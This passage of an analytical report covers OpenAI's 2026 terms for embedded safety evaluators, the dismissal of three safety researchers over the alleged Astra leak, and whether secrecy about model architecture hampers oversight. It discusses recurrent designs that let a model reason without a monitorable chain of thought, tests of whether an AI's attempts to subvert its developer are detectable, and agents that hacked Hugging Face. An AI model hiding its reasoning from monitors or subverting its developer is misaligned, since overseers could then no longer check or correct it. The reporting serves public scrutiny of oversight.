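A separate rule covers what Apollo learns from employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitoring system during a training run. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo established it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions, but without revealing what the engineer had said.

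Critics have compared these terms with the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Her comments appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers". That restriction resembles the reported rule on Strawberry, which covered one project rather than the whole company.

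Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's main points rest on terms that OpenAI and Apollo published.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

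Both descriptions can be accurate. The assessors will see unreleased models and training records that very few outsiders have seen. But the November terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, since an employee does not normally have a six-week pass or a list of approved colleagues.

Evaluators may lack Slack access because OpenAI's compartments are weak. A company that keeps each sensitive project in a restricted channel can give an evaluator an ordinary employee's account without exposing those projects, but the account would expose far more if researchers discussed their methods in channels that everyone can read. OpenAI could have other reasons to keep outsiders off Slack, such as protecting personal messages, so this is only weak evidence about how it organizes its channels.

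### The Astra leak and the three dismissals

OpenAI had fired the three researchers about six weeks before it announced these agreements. Tomek Korbak worked on safety, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, based on interviews, a statement from Wang and OpenAI's replies.

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence". A recurrent model feeds its internal results back into itself, so it can reason for longer without writing anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, which suggests that at least part of the story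 was accurate.

OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In September, security staff called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

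OpenAI said the three safety researchers had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which the company's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The leaders said OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

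All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, and METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for that inquiry. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he had permission to discuss a proposal on AI designs with Greenblatt, and had removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

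OpenAI's statement and the researchers' denials do not necessarily conflict. Korbak said he was told he had used "unsanctioned channels", and an employee can break a rule about channels without revealing a secret. OpenAI confirmed it had not approved Signal for this use, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In its 9 October statement, OpenAI did not accuse the three of giving Astra's design to the press.

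The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because OpenAI cannot read them and the researchers cannot use them to show that they were harmless. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That is true for protecting against outside hackers, but an employer investigating a leak could reasonably find it suspicious.

The dispute resembles the one over Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. The Free Press Journal reports that Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both years, staff who consulted outsiders about safety disagreed with OpenAI about what counted as leaking.

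The 2026 dismissals are strong evidence that OpenAI enforces its rules on sensitive information, at least sometimes. Outsiders cannot judge whether it enforced them fairly, because OpenAI has published neither the evidence nor the rules it says the three broke. There is also no public evidence that the investigation found whoever spoke to The Information.

### Access that nobody removed

Wang told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI said it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to that email, but it had not done so. In September, she said, she mistakenly opened a sensitive message addressed to the executive, reported it immediately, and did not share its contents.

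OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. She may have meant that Wang's permission was legitimate but the company objected to how Wang used it. The two sides also seem to disagree about whether Wang opened the email once by accident or repeatedly.

If Wang is right about her request, she could read an executive's messages for months after saying she did not need to. A need-to-know rule depends on removing such permissions, and an executive's inbox may contain secrets from many projects. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had cut back unneeded permissions, but Wang apparently kept hers into September. This is one example, from someone in a dispute with the company, and does little to show how often OpenAI leaves old permissions in place. Still, OpenAI did not deny in its reported reply that she had the access.

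### Whether secrecy about designs obstructs oversight

The researchers had been warning colleagues about designs like the one attributed to Astra. Reasoning models write out their working in an internal chain of thought, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers used these chains of thought to investigate the agents that hacked Hugging Face. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this way of seeing how a model makes decisions.

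How much a scratchpad reveals depends partly on a model's architecture. An evaluator who does not know the architecture can still compare what the model writes with what it does, but will find it harder to tell how much reasoning happens outside the scratchpad. That evaluator also cannot warn about a risky design before the company has trained a model with it.

By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI were proposing that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Someone would have to check that each company complied, which would require knowing something about its designs. Anthropic's exception for architecture and OpenAI's right to withhold intellectual property would both make that difficult. A person familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant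 to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

Apollo's assessment, for example, will test four claims, one of which is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI would be detectable. If Astra or a later model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down, its architecture is directly relevant to that claim. OpenAI could decline to show Apollo the architecture, and Apollo could then report that this limited its conclusions.

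OpenAI has practical reasons for caution. Evaluators work with several competing labs, and a person who learns an architecture could remember it and pass it on. During the Hugging Face inquiry, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Thieves may also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

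OpenAI agrees with the researchers about the scratchpads more than the dispute suggests, and the remaining disagreement is about who gets to check them. OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor frontier models requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, and points to its published research on the subject. Pachocki has also said he worries about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

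A company could answer an evaluator's question with a summary instead of the design, as RAND suggests for questions between teams. For example, OpenAI might state how much computation a model can do between written steps. This would protect most of the secret, but the evaluator would have to trust the summary, and part of an evaluator's job is to check the company's claims. Letting one or two evaluators inspect the design on the company's premises would solve that problem but somewhat increase the risk of a leak.

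Oversight also depends on employees being willing to talk. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI says it encourages internal debate and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under the November terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.
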